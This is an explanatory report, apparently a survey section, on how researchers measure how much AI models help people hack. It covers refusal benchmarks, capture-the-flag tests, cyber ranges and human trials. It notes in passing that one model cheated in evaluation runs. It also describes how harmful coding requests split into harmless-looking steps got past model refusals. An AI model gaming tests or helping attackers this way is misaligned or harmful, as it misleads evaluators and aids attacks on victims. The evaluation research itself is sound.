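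Even a correct answer that earns full marks may provide no uplift, because of how Souly and colleagues chose their questions. They criticised earlier lists for being repetitive, vague or unanswerable. In AdvBench, for example, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, while another list asks for a cancer diagnosis without mentioning any symptoms. They did not object to questions that a search engine could answer, and selected their own 313 so that a non-expert with Google could write a top-scoring answer to any of them in under an hour. That makes the replies easy to check and safe to publish, but a model with a perfect score has matched what a reasonably persistent searcher could do, and has mostly saved that person some time.

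Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that safety research should rely less on fixed lists of this kind and more on experiments that measure how much more people can do with a model than with conventional tools alone.

### Searching for the same answers

Mazeika and colleagues made a small comparison with web search. One of them took 20 random requests from each of three collections and spent ten minutes looking for the answers on Google. The search found answers to 50% of the requests from AdvBench and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, another early list. It found none for HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which include details the model has to use, such as a set of documents to compare.

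One person did the searching, and that person had helped design the requests that proved unsearchable. With 20 requests, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, and a result of zero with a rate of up to 17%, but the gap is still too wide to be chance. It suggests that a search engine is a good substitute for a model when the question is general and a poor one when the question is about the asker's own situation. The models Mazeika and colleagues tested also complied with the contextual requests considerably more often than with the ordinary ones, so in this benchmark the safeguards were weakest where a model could add most.

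The argument that written answers add something to a web search starts with the limits of published guides, which describe somebody else's router or website. When a beginner gets an error message that the guide doesn't mention, they have to find a page by someone who had the same problem or give up. With a chatbot, they can describe their own set-up, paste in the message and get an explanation, corrected code and a suggestion for what to try next. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on the security blog Schneier on Security, calls modern AI systems "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm, and argues that they separate the ability to do something from the skill it used to require. As Sperisen and colleagues note, unskilled attackers used to depend on programs prepared by more skilled people, whereas a model can write one on request.

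The essay goes further and claims that small open models are as good as the leading closed ones, which doesn't fit the lag of several months that AISI measured on hacking tasks. Its main argument depends on where beginners get stuck, not on that claim. A model that keeps answering their questions may well get them through if they fail because they can't interpret an error or can't program, and Aguirre and colleagues looked for this kind of help to novices in their trial. But if beginners fail because the owner has installed the latest updates, the model can only prolong the attempt.

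An experiment can test this if the comparison group has internet access. In one reported by Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), participants first attempted a hacking challenge with the open internet and no language model, then a different challenge with a model. Novices completed 32 phases of the attack in the first round and 39 in the second, or 22% more. Novices who reached the same points in both rounds were about 9 minutes faster per phase with the model. However, the difference in speed was not statistically significant for either novices (p = 0.34) or experts (p = 0.75), so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

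The order of the rounds is also a problem, because everyone used the internet first and had already had some practice by the time they got the model. The two challenges may not have been equally hard either. According to the report, the design does not allow sound conclusions about whether the model caused the gain. Having half the participants start with the model would have been better.

Researchers on biological weapons have made the same comparison more often, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises their studies. A 2024 exercise with 15 teams found no significant difference between those with the web and those with the web plus a language model (p = 0.64). OpenAI's experiment that year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. In a 2026 study with newer models, however, 57 novices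 answered computer-based biology tasks with 4.16 times the accuracy when they had a model. When Anthropic tested eight people on practical laboratory work in 2025, it found no evidence of uplift. Eight people are too few to rule out even a large effect, and the studies used different models, but the pattern fits the idea that a model's text helps most when the task is to produce text. Breaking into a website is closer to that than laboratory work is, since the attacker does it all by typing, and breaking into a Wi-Fi network is somewhere in between.

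### Script Kiddie Uplift

A script kiddie is a low-skilled attacker who looks for easy opportunities and relies on other people's code. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied how much model-written code from mid-2025 could help such people. They designed eight tasks that a novice could realistically attempt with few resources. The tasks cover five of the tactics, or categories of attackers' actions grouped by purpose, in the standard catalogue MITRE ATT&CK.

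The researchers divided each task into smaller steps, which experts checked for feasibility. Each request looked harmless on its own. The researchers then gave the steps to ten models from four families and assessed whether the models refused and whether the resulting code was complete enough to use. The models rarely refused, even though they identified the safety concerns when asked about them separately. Most produced complete code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini came closest to producing code that was ready to use.

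Refusal benchmarks can overstate uplift by counting useless answers, as Souly and colleagues showed. They can also understate it, because they typically present the whole harmful request at once, and a model that refuses the full request might supply the same help in pieces.

In the last part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, some with model-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

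A second analysis was less clear. Che and colleagues estimated, for each task, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the code would get further than a randomly chosen person without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The combined estimate for the eight tasks was 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.72, which is consistent with no effect or even a slight disadvantage. Che and colleagues think that eight tasks were probably too few to detect the difference. That is plausible, since both estimates are in the same direction, but only one of the two reasonable methods clearly supports the result.

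The weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who did tasks under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the ranking came from their results without the code, part of this gain could be regression to the mean, because some people rank low after a bad day and would have done better the next time anyway. Comparing them with people who did two tasks without the code would show how much of the gain this explains.

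Even with these doubts, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, which found a modest effect, is better evidence about written help than any refusal rate, because it uses the right baseline and records what people managed to do.

### Websites

Most of the research on websites has tested agents, so it shows what models can do more directly than how much their written advice helps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024 by Fang and colleagues. In one, an agent running on GPT-4 had five attempts at each of 15 types of website vulnerability and exploited 11 of them (73.3%). In the other, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 publicly known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it did not.

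Those percentages correspond to 13 vulnerabilities with the descriptions and 1 without them. The descriptions were short texts that anybody could look up, so public information was essential to the result. The experiment doesn't show how much the model added to that information, because no group of people worked from the same descriptions without a model.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and harder test. It uses 40 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. All 40 were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, affected free, open-source web software, had a severity rating of "critical", and could be reproduced by the researchers. The researchers ran each vulnerable application in an isolated environment, and took between 5 and 24 hours to prepare each one and confirm that the exploit worked. The agent either received the published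 description of the vulnerability or had to find the vulnerability without it. It succeeded if it achieved any one of eight goals, such as reading protected files, changing the database or making the site stop responding, and a program on the server checked the outcome.

With the description and five attempts, an agent designed for CTFs exploited 1 of the 40 vulnerabilities (2.5%). The best result was 5 of the 40 (13%), from a team of agents with access to existing hacking tools. Those tools are part of the baseline, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the model. An ordinary user might have exploited some of the five with the same tools and no model.

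These scores are now out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects later results on the same benchmark and reports a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This score is not exactly comparable with those from 2025, because it covers only 34 of the 40 tasks and researchers had corrected faults in the benchmark in the meantime. But even if the model had failed all six missing tasks, its score would still be about 77%. The conclusion by He and colleagues in July 2026 that agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities, even when given a description, was therefore already out of date.

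All 40 applications in CVE-Bench have a serious vulnerability, but the website of a particular shop an attacker has picked may have none. Scores can also depend heavily on whether the test includes ordinary defences. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, some targets sit behind a web application firewall, which filters suspicious traffic before it reaches the site. Every agent tested scored zero on those tasks, though newer models may do better.

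### Wi-Fi

Published measurements for Wi-Fi are scarce. A review by He and colleagues covered 81 papers from 2023 to June 2026 and listed 19 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks is about Wi-Fi, and only one of the papers is, a study by Al-Sinani and Mitchell. One likely reason is that researchers can run identical copies of a vulnerable website on a thousand computers, while radio conditions change from minute to minute.

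Al-Sinani and Mitchell used GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, to advise a human security tester. The system summarised the networks within range, and the model ranked them by how promising they looked and explained why. The human chose the target and approved every active step, and existing tools did the technical work. The researchers ran the tests on networks they had permission to attack.

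The model's rankings often agreed with expert judgement, and Al-Sinani and Mitchell conclude that its help made target selection more accurate and the whole assessment more efficient. But they had no comparison group, and they leave it to future work to measure the tester's speed and accuracy and to compare the model with existing Wi-Fi tools. Those tools rank networks by simple rules, such as signal strength, and the study doesn't show how often the model would have chosen better. Advice that matches an expert's judgement is of little use to an expert. It might help a novice, but the study didn't test any novices.

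Their experience illustrates the limits of written advice. The researchers could not successfully test some networks that had looked promising in the scan a little earlier, because the devices using them had become less active. Other networks unexpectedly became easier to test. The model had only a snapshot of the conditions and could not adjust as they changed, and small changes in the order or wording of the data sometimes altered its ranking. The researchers worked mainly with older Wi-Fi security standards, and their prototype had limited support for the newest one.

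A more capable model with continuous access to the scan might perform better. Researchers could measure what it adds by giving two groups of novices the same test networks, hardware and free tools, and letting only one group use the model. None of the 81 papers reports such an experiment for Wi-Fi.

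## What do hacking challenges and simulated networks measure?

Much of the published evidence on models and hacking comes from tests in which an AI agent works alone. Evaluators give the agent a practice target and count how often it succeeds. These tests are cheaper than trials with people, and evaluators can repeat them whenever a new model comes out. The targets range from single puzzles that a student could solve to simulated company networks that would occupy an expert for days.

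### One challenge from start to finish

In a CTF evaluation, the target may be a website or a compiled program. The evaluators hide the flag where only someone who has exploited the target's vulnerability should be able to read it. The agent gets a short task description and a command line with ordinary security software.

Evaluators also limit how long the agent can work, usually by capping the number of tokens it can use. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the cap for each attempt was 2.5 million tokens on easier tasks, about as much text as twenty novels, and 50 million on harder ones.

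When the agent submits a flag, a program compares it with the real one. This is a big advantage over refusal benchmarks, because an agent can't pass with a plausible answer if it hasn't found the hidden string. But it can sometimes get the flag through a forbidden shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs, so evaluators also have to check how an agent got the flag.

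Agents don't do the same thing every time, so AISI gives each model five or ten attempts at each task. The two common ways to report the results are the average success rate across all attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once. Suppose an agent has five attempts at each of ten tasks, and it solves five tasks every time, three tasks once each, and two never. Its average success rate is 28 out of 50, or 56%, but it has solved 80% of the tasks at least once.

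A model's average success rate can be much lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model succeeded 59% of the time on ten long attack scenarios, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The number solved at least once matters more when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the average success rate matters more when the first failure would alert the victim.

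### Rating the difficulty

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. AISI sorts tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. The lowest level is technical non-experts, such as data analysts, followed by apprentices with roughly 1 to 3 years of security experience, practitioners with 3 to 10, and experts with more than 10. These boundaries are approximate, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described apprentices as having less than a year of experience.

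*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, measures difficulty instead by how long the first team took to solve each one in the original contest. The hardest took almost 25 hours. Without hints, agents in 2024 solved no challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

First-solve times are precise and easy to collect, but they come from the fastest of many teams, whose members could work in parallel, so a typical expert working alone would take longer. The drawback of using years of experience is that they describe a kind of person, not something measured on the task itself.

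On AISI's scale, the best models of late 2023 solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and the best models about two years later solved half. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model had solved an expert-level task, and the first success came later in 2025. AISI set a token limit for the expert-level tasks twenty times as high as for the apprentice-level tasks, so the success rates at the two levels aren't directly comparable.

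### Time horizons

A time horizon puts tasks of different lengths on one scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software engineering, and other researchers have applied it to hacking. They collect tasks of many lengths and time human experts on them, or ask experts to estimate the time. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

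P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so a model with a 3-hour horizon still fails half the time on 3-hour tasks. If k is 1, that model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a 45-minute task and a 20% chance on a 12-hour task.

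The firm Lyptus Research applied the method to 291 hacking tasks in 2026, with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024.

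Lyptus measured that three-hour horizon with a limit of 2 million tokens. When it raised the limit to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress, an increase that large would otherwise take about ten months. Horizons are therefore hardly comparable unless the models had similar token limits.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, fast enough to almost triple in a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, which would make them almost 6 times as long in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

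It is hard to tell how far above, because AISI had too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model hardly ever fails, a curve can't show the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%.

AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task partly because success rates without the limit were so high that it could not calculate time horizons. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

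The human times are also uncertain, which can affect the measured horizon considerably. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, while AISI put the figure at over an hour in the middle of the same year. Peters had used Cybench's first-solve times as the main guide to how long other challenges would take people, and later agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low result.

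The studies agree more closely on how fast time horizons grow than on how long they are. Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to the later figures from Lyptus and AISI. If every human time is too short by the same factor, all the horizons shrink by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months also stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

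A horizon in expert hours roughly measures the labour a model saves an expert. A novice who could never have finished the task alone gains the ability to do it, rather than saving hours of work, and the horizon doesn't measure how many novices would have managed without the model.

### The Last Ones

Most CTFs test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company may need dozens of steps in a row, and even a very capable agent can fail at one of them. If each of 32 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the agent has only one try at each, it completes the whole chain in 19% of runs. To complete half its runs, it needs a success rate of about 98% per step. Small gains in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap in completed attacks.

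The 32-step range that AISI also used to compare open-weight and closed models is called "The Last Ones". The agent must steal data from a protected internal database in a network of about 20 machines. It starts with a foothold in the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can gain one. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

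Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in April 2026. Published counts of its successes differ because AISI tested two versions. The early version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

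With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence. The early version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

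In Cooling Tower, the early version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range before it reached the industrial equipment. Its score of zero therefore doesn't show that it lacked the skills to attack that equipment.

AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview result that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a foothold, but that it was uncertain how the model would do against a well-defended one. The Last Ones had no defenders, so an agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

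Results from an independent, open set of ranges were less dramatic at about the same time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found in June that leading agents could exploit real website vulnerabilities and make progress through company-like networks, but their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in. Newer models have since done far better on AISI's hardest range.

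### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had planted a route through the network, and the aim was to test whether a model could find its own.

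Both OpenAI models did so the first time AISI tried them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
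| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, leaving it with 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

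*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes substantial caveats to these results. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. Automated security software protected the machines, but there was no security team, and no AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines' updates dated from before September 2026.

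The agent only had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. A real attacker would usually have more to do after that, such as finding valuable data there, getting it out or demanding a ransom.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the agent reach internal services without first breaking into other machines. This removed part of the intended attack chain, so the 12 successes in 12 runs are weaker evidence about a complete attack than they seem. However, the internal services were still protected, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even though it presumably had the same access.

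Some other differences from a real company could make the range easier or harder to attack. The network was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no cloud services. It also had no real users, who can be tricked, and none of the forgotten old systems that businesses tend to accumulate, which often have vulnerabilities. In those two respects, Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than many real networks.

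The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference, because adding one can change the result completely. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time when unopposed. The researchers then added a defending agent running on Opus 4.6. In a simulated military network, it contained the attack in 48 minutes, and the attacker took over none of the 15 machines. In a simulated business network, the attacker still got in, but it needed three times as long and took over 45% fewer machines. These results show that a score against an undefended network can't be assumed to hold against a defended one. They come from two scenarios with models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show that an AI defender would have saved Zero Energy.

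### Saturation, contamination and effort

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer separates them by ability. Irregular's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, carried out in cooperation with OpenAI, shows saturation within a single set of results. The short tasks test individual skills, the long scenarios require a complete attack, and the last four rows come from 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware.

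| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6 points |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% | 15 points |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1 point |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% | 32 points |
| Real systems: easy | 14% | 63% | 49 points |
| Real systems: medium | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Real systems: hard | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
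| Real systems: elite | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The first row understates the difference between the two models, because the older one had already scored 94% and no successor could gain more than 6 points. The elite challenges are uninformative because they are so hard that two models of very different ability can both score zero. Difficulty ratings can also be wrong. Irregular sorted the real systems by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra did better on the "hard" ones than on the "medium" ones.

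The newer model's ability to evade detection changed little, even though there was plenty of room to improve. This suggests that the model got much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden, which matters a good deal when a network has defenders.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the tasks or their solutions. Competitors often publish their solutions after a CTF, so a model may have been trained on the answer to a challenge from an old contest. If so, its score partly measures memorization. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using recent challenges or keeping their tasks private, as AISI does with the details of its high-risk tasks.

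Contamination also makes uplift harder to measure. If the solution is on the internet, a person with a search engine might find it too. The model's score then overstates its skill, and the web-search baseline is also higher than it would be on an unfamiliar target. The test can still exaggerate the difference the model makes.

Contamination can't explain the best recent results. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in Irregular's tests, including one in a widely used database system. Nobody had published these vulnerabilities, so the model can't have memorised their solutions. Zero Energy was also new, and AISI had not planned a route through it.

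Scores also depend on how hard the evaluators try to get good performance out of a model. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold, giving the same model better instructions and tools. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. The improved agent needed only about 13% as many tokens as the old one to solve a quarter of the tasks.

Models also get further with larger token budgets, and an attacker needs no technical skill to buy more tokens. When UK AISI compared seven models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers did not see the gains stop.

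As a result, a low score is more ambiguous than a high one. The model may be weak, or the evaluators may have given it too few tokens or a poor scaffold. But if an agent solves a new, private task without cheating, it is clearly capable of doing so.

### From a score to uplift

AISI lists human uplift studies as a separate method from CTFs and ranges, and with good reason, since an agent's score comes without a control group. The score can still set a minimum. A person who is able to start the agent and leave it alone should succeed at least as often as the agent does by itself. So, for that person:

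Uplift ≥ agent's success rate − success rate at the baseline

The inequality is useful when the agent's score is very high and the attacker could have done little alone, but a low score puts the minimum uplift close to zero or below it. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, so it is fair to assume that hardly any novice could complete it with a search engine and free tools. If so, the model's uplift for a novice on this range is at least about 60 percentage points.

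For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the same reasoning gives a minimum of almost 100 percentage points. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, so a cautious evaluator might put the minimum at 74 points. That is still far larger than the smallest difference most human trials can detect.

This minimum depends on the baseline as much as any other measure of uplift does. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, so compared with an attacker who has only that model, GPT-6.2 Astra raises the success rate by up to 100 percentage points. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't raise the success rate at all, because both models solved the range in every completed run. But GPT-6.2 Astra improved in ways that success rates don't measure, as the median cost fell from $429 to $168 and the median time fell by almost two thirds.

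The argument also holds only if the attacker has the model as AISI tested it, without working safeguards, and knows how to set up an agent. The second condition is becoming easier to meet, since the agent Sperisen and colleagues tested needed no security expertise from its user.

A score also applies only to real targets that resemble the test. A score on an undefended range gives a minimum for what a model can do against undefended networks, but it doesn't show how the model would do against a bank with a security team. Sperisen and colleagues add that CTFs test only attackers, while defenders may be improving with the same technology. A model could therefore help an attacker much more against last year's defences than against this year's.

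Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet whose release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a forecast. It is a weaker argument against the scores as measures of capability, because an attack also requires somebody who wants to carry it out, can get past the safeguards and picks a target that the model can handle.

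A low score does not similarly limit how much an agent could help a person. An agent that completes 31 of the 32 steps but always stalls on the last has a success rate of zero. If a person can do that step, the two together might succeed every time, and the person's uplift could be close to 100 percentage points. AISI notes that a human steering the agent might also have improved on the Zero Energy results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

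## What happened when people were given a model and compared with people who were not?

To find out how much a model helps a human attacker, researchers have to compare how people perform with and without it. Such experiments are still rare and mostly small. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 of them, in fields including biology and medicine, with the researchers who ran them. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest almost 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16, for commercial or security reasons.

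### Why researchers assign the model at random

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams assisted by AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams were much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them.

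The headline attributes both results to the agents, even though this was a contest in which nobody assigned agents to teams at random. An experienced team that takes the trouble to set up an agent may also practise more than its rivals, and a weak team may rely on one because its members can't do much themselves. Having 1,078 teams doesn't solve this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased difference.

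Uplift is the difference between how well a person would do on a challenge with the model and how well they would do without it. A single attempt shows only one of these results. If a coin toss decides who gets the model, talent, experience and patience are spread about equally between the two groups. The average result of the group without the model then shows roughly how the other group would have done without it. The groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

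A benchmark can't compare people who have a model with people who don't, because it tests the model alone. A person using a chatbot may fail a challenge that the chatbot could solve by itself, because they ask the wrong question or don't believe the right answer.

### Meta's before-and-after study

Meta's 2024 experiment in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* compared using the open internet with using the Llama 3 405B model. Participants were not randomly assigned, and the experiment shows the problems this can cause. The 62 volunteers were all Meta employees. Half were experts, with experience such as professional hacking, realistic capture-the-flag contests or hacking certifications. The other half were classed as novices, though they had technical backgrounds.

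Each of the two rounds lasted an hour, with a break of five to ten minutes before participants got the model. They used it as an unmoderated chatbot and copied text between the chat window and their hacking tools. Hack The Box hosted the two challenges, and most of its users had rated both in the three easiest of its ten difficulty categories. Each challenge had four phases, from surveying the target to taking full control of it.

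The 31 novices completed only 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, which is 26% and 31% of the 124 possible per round. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it, and one of them said the AI was "as bad as I am" at the challenges.

The participants' opinions did not reliably show how much the model had helped. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, but the correlation between people's answers and their measured gains in speed was below 0.2. The novices also reported a significant reduction in mental effort, which could matter for someone who would otherwise give up, even if it made little difference within an hour.

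Everybody had the model second, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice and tiredness. If practice alone accounted for 5 of the novices' 7 extra phases, the model added only 2. If tiredness reduced their total by 5, the model added 12. The experts' small decline is just as hard to interpret.

Meta randomised which of the two challenges came first, so any difference in difficulty should roughly cancel out. A reviewer also checked participants' reported times against records of their sessions.

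Researchers can separate the model's effect from practice with a crossover design, in which half the participants have the model first and the other half have it second. Suppose the model is worth M phases and the second hour is worth L phases more than the first. Then:

Change for people who get the model second = L + M

Change for people who get the model first = L − M

Half the difference between the two changes = M

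Each person also serves as their own comparison, so differences in talent largely cancel out and the study needs fewer people. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a crossover experiment on whether models help freelance developers repair vulnerabilities, and calculates that 60 participants are enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

A crossover can still mislead if having the model first changes how people work afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes then performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. If the same happens in hacking, people who start with the model will do worse in their second hour than if they had never used it,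 and the calculation will overstate how much the model helps. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model to some people and never to the others, but they will need more participants.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. They recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person analysed two programs of similar length and complexity, one with a language model and one with the model features switched off. The researchers chose at random which program came with the model. Participants could choose among five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the default, GPT-4o.

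Participants explained in writing how someone could obtain the flag, but didn't carry out the attack. Two experts graded each explanation from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided the score by the minutes spent on it. This "understanding rate" rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute for novices, an improvement of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). The rate for expert participants didn't change significantly. In some cases the model harmed their work, particularly when it gave them false information about vulnerabilities.

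The novices' gain is hard to interpret because it was measured in points per minute. Someone who earns 2 points and stops after 20 minutes has a higher rate (0.10) than someone who earns 6 points in 90 minutes (0.07). Participants chose when to stop and received the same $50 gift card whether or not they solved the challenges. A model that made novices feel finished sooner could therefore raise their rate without improving their understanding.

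These novices also had two years' experience of reverse engineering on average, so they were not beginners, and the researchers had deliberately looked for people who had already used language models for it. Basque and colleagues report that novices with the model matched the experts, but they base this on finding no significant difference between them, and a comparison of groups of 24 could easily miss a real one.

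### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran a larger trial that asked people to complete whole attacks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains of different difficulty.

The trial's 157 participants fell into two main tiers of skill, novices and technical participants. Sperisen and colleagues note that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the trial was about attackers below expert level. About half of the participants could use AI, and the rest could not. Those with access used the models as chatbots. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

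RAND's summary of the trial describes the control groups as "without AI access" but doesn't list the resources they had instead. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the results measure uplift over a web search or over something more limited.

Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether novices or technical participants completed a whole attack chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains in the eight hours allowed, with or without AI.

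AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as "onboarding" uplift. If they are right, a chatbot could encourage more people to attempt attacks without enabling many of them to finish one.

### What an insignificant result leaves open

A difference between the groups is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a difference at least as large would occur in fewer than 5% of trials of a model that had no effect. When a result is not significant, chance is a plausible explanation, but the model may still have a large effect. How much the result rules out depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

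Researchers usually aim for 80% power. For two equal groups, the smallest difference in success rates that a trial can detect with that power is approximately:

Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the typical success rate and n is the number of people in each group. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between trials. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance test and 0.84 for 80% power.

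The trial's 157 participants were in two groups of about 78. If about half of all participants succeed, the smallest detectable difference between the groups is 22 percentage points. In a tier that contains half the participants, each group has about 39 people, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 32 points. The trial could therefore easily miss a real uplift of 18 points among novices.

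*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. The 2.8 in the formula then becomes 3.65. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a difference when the success rate is near 50%.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference, 5% test | Smallest detectable difference, 0.5% test |
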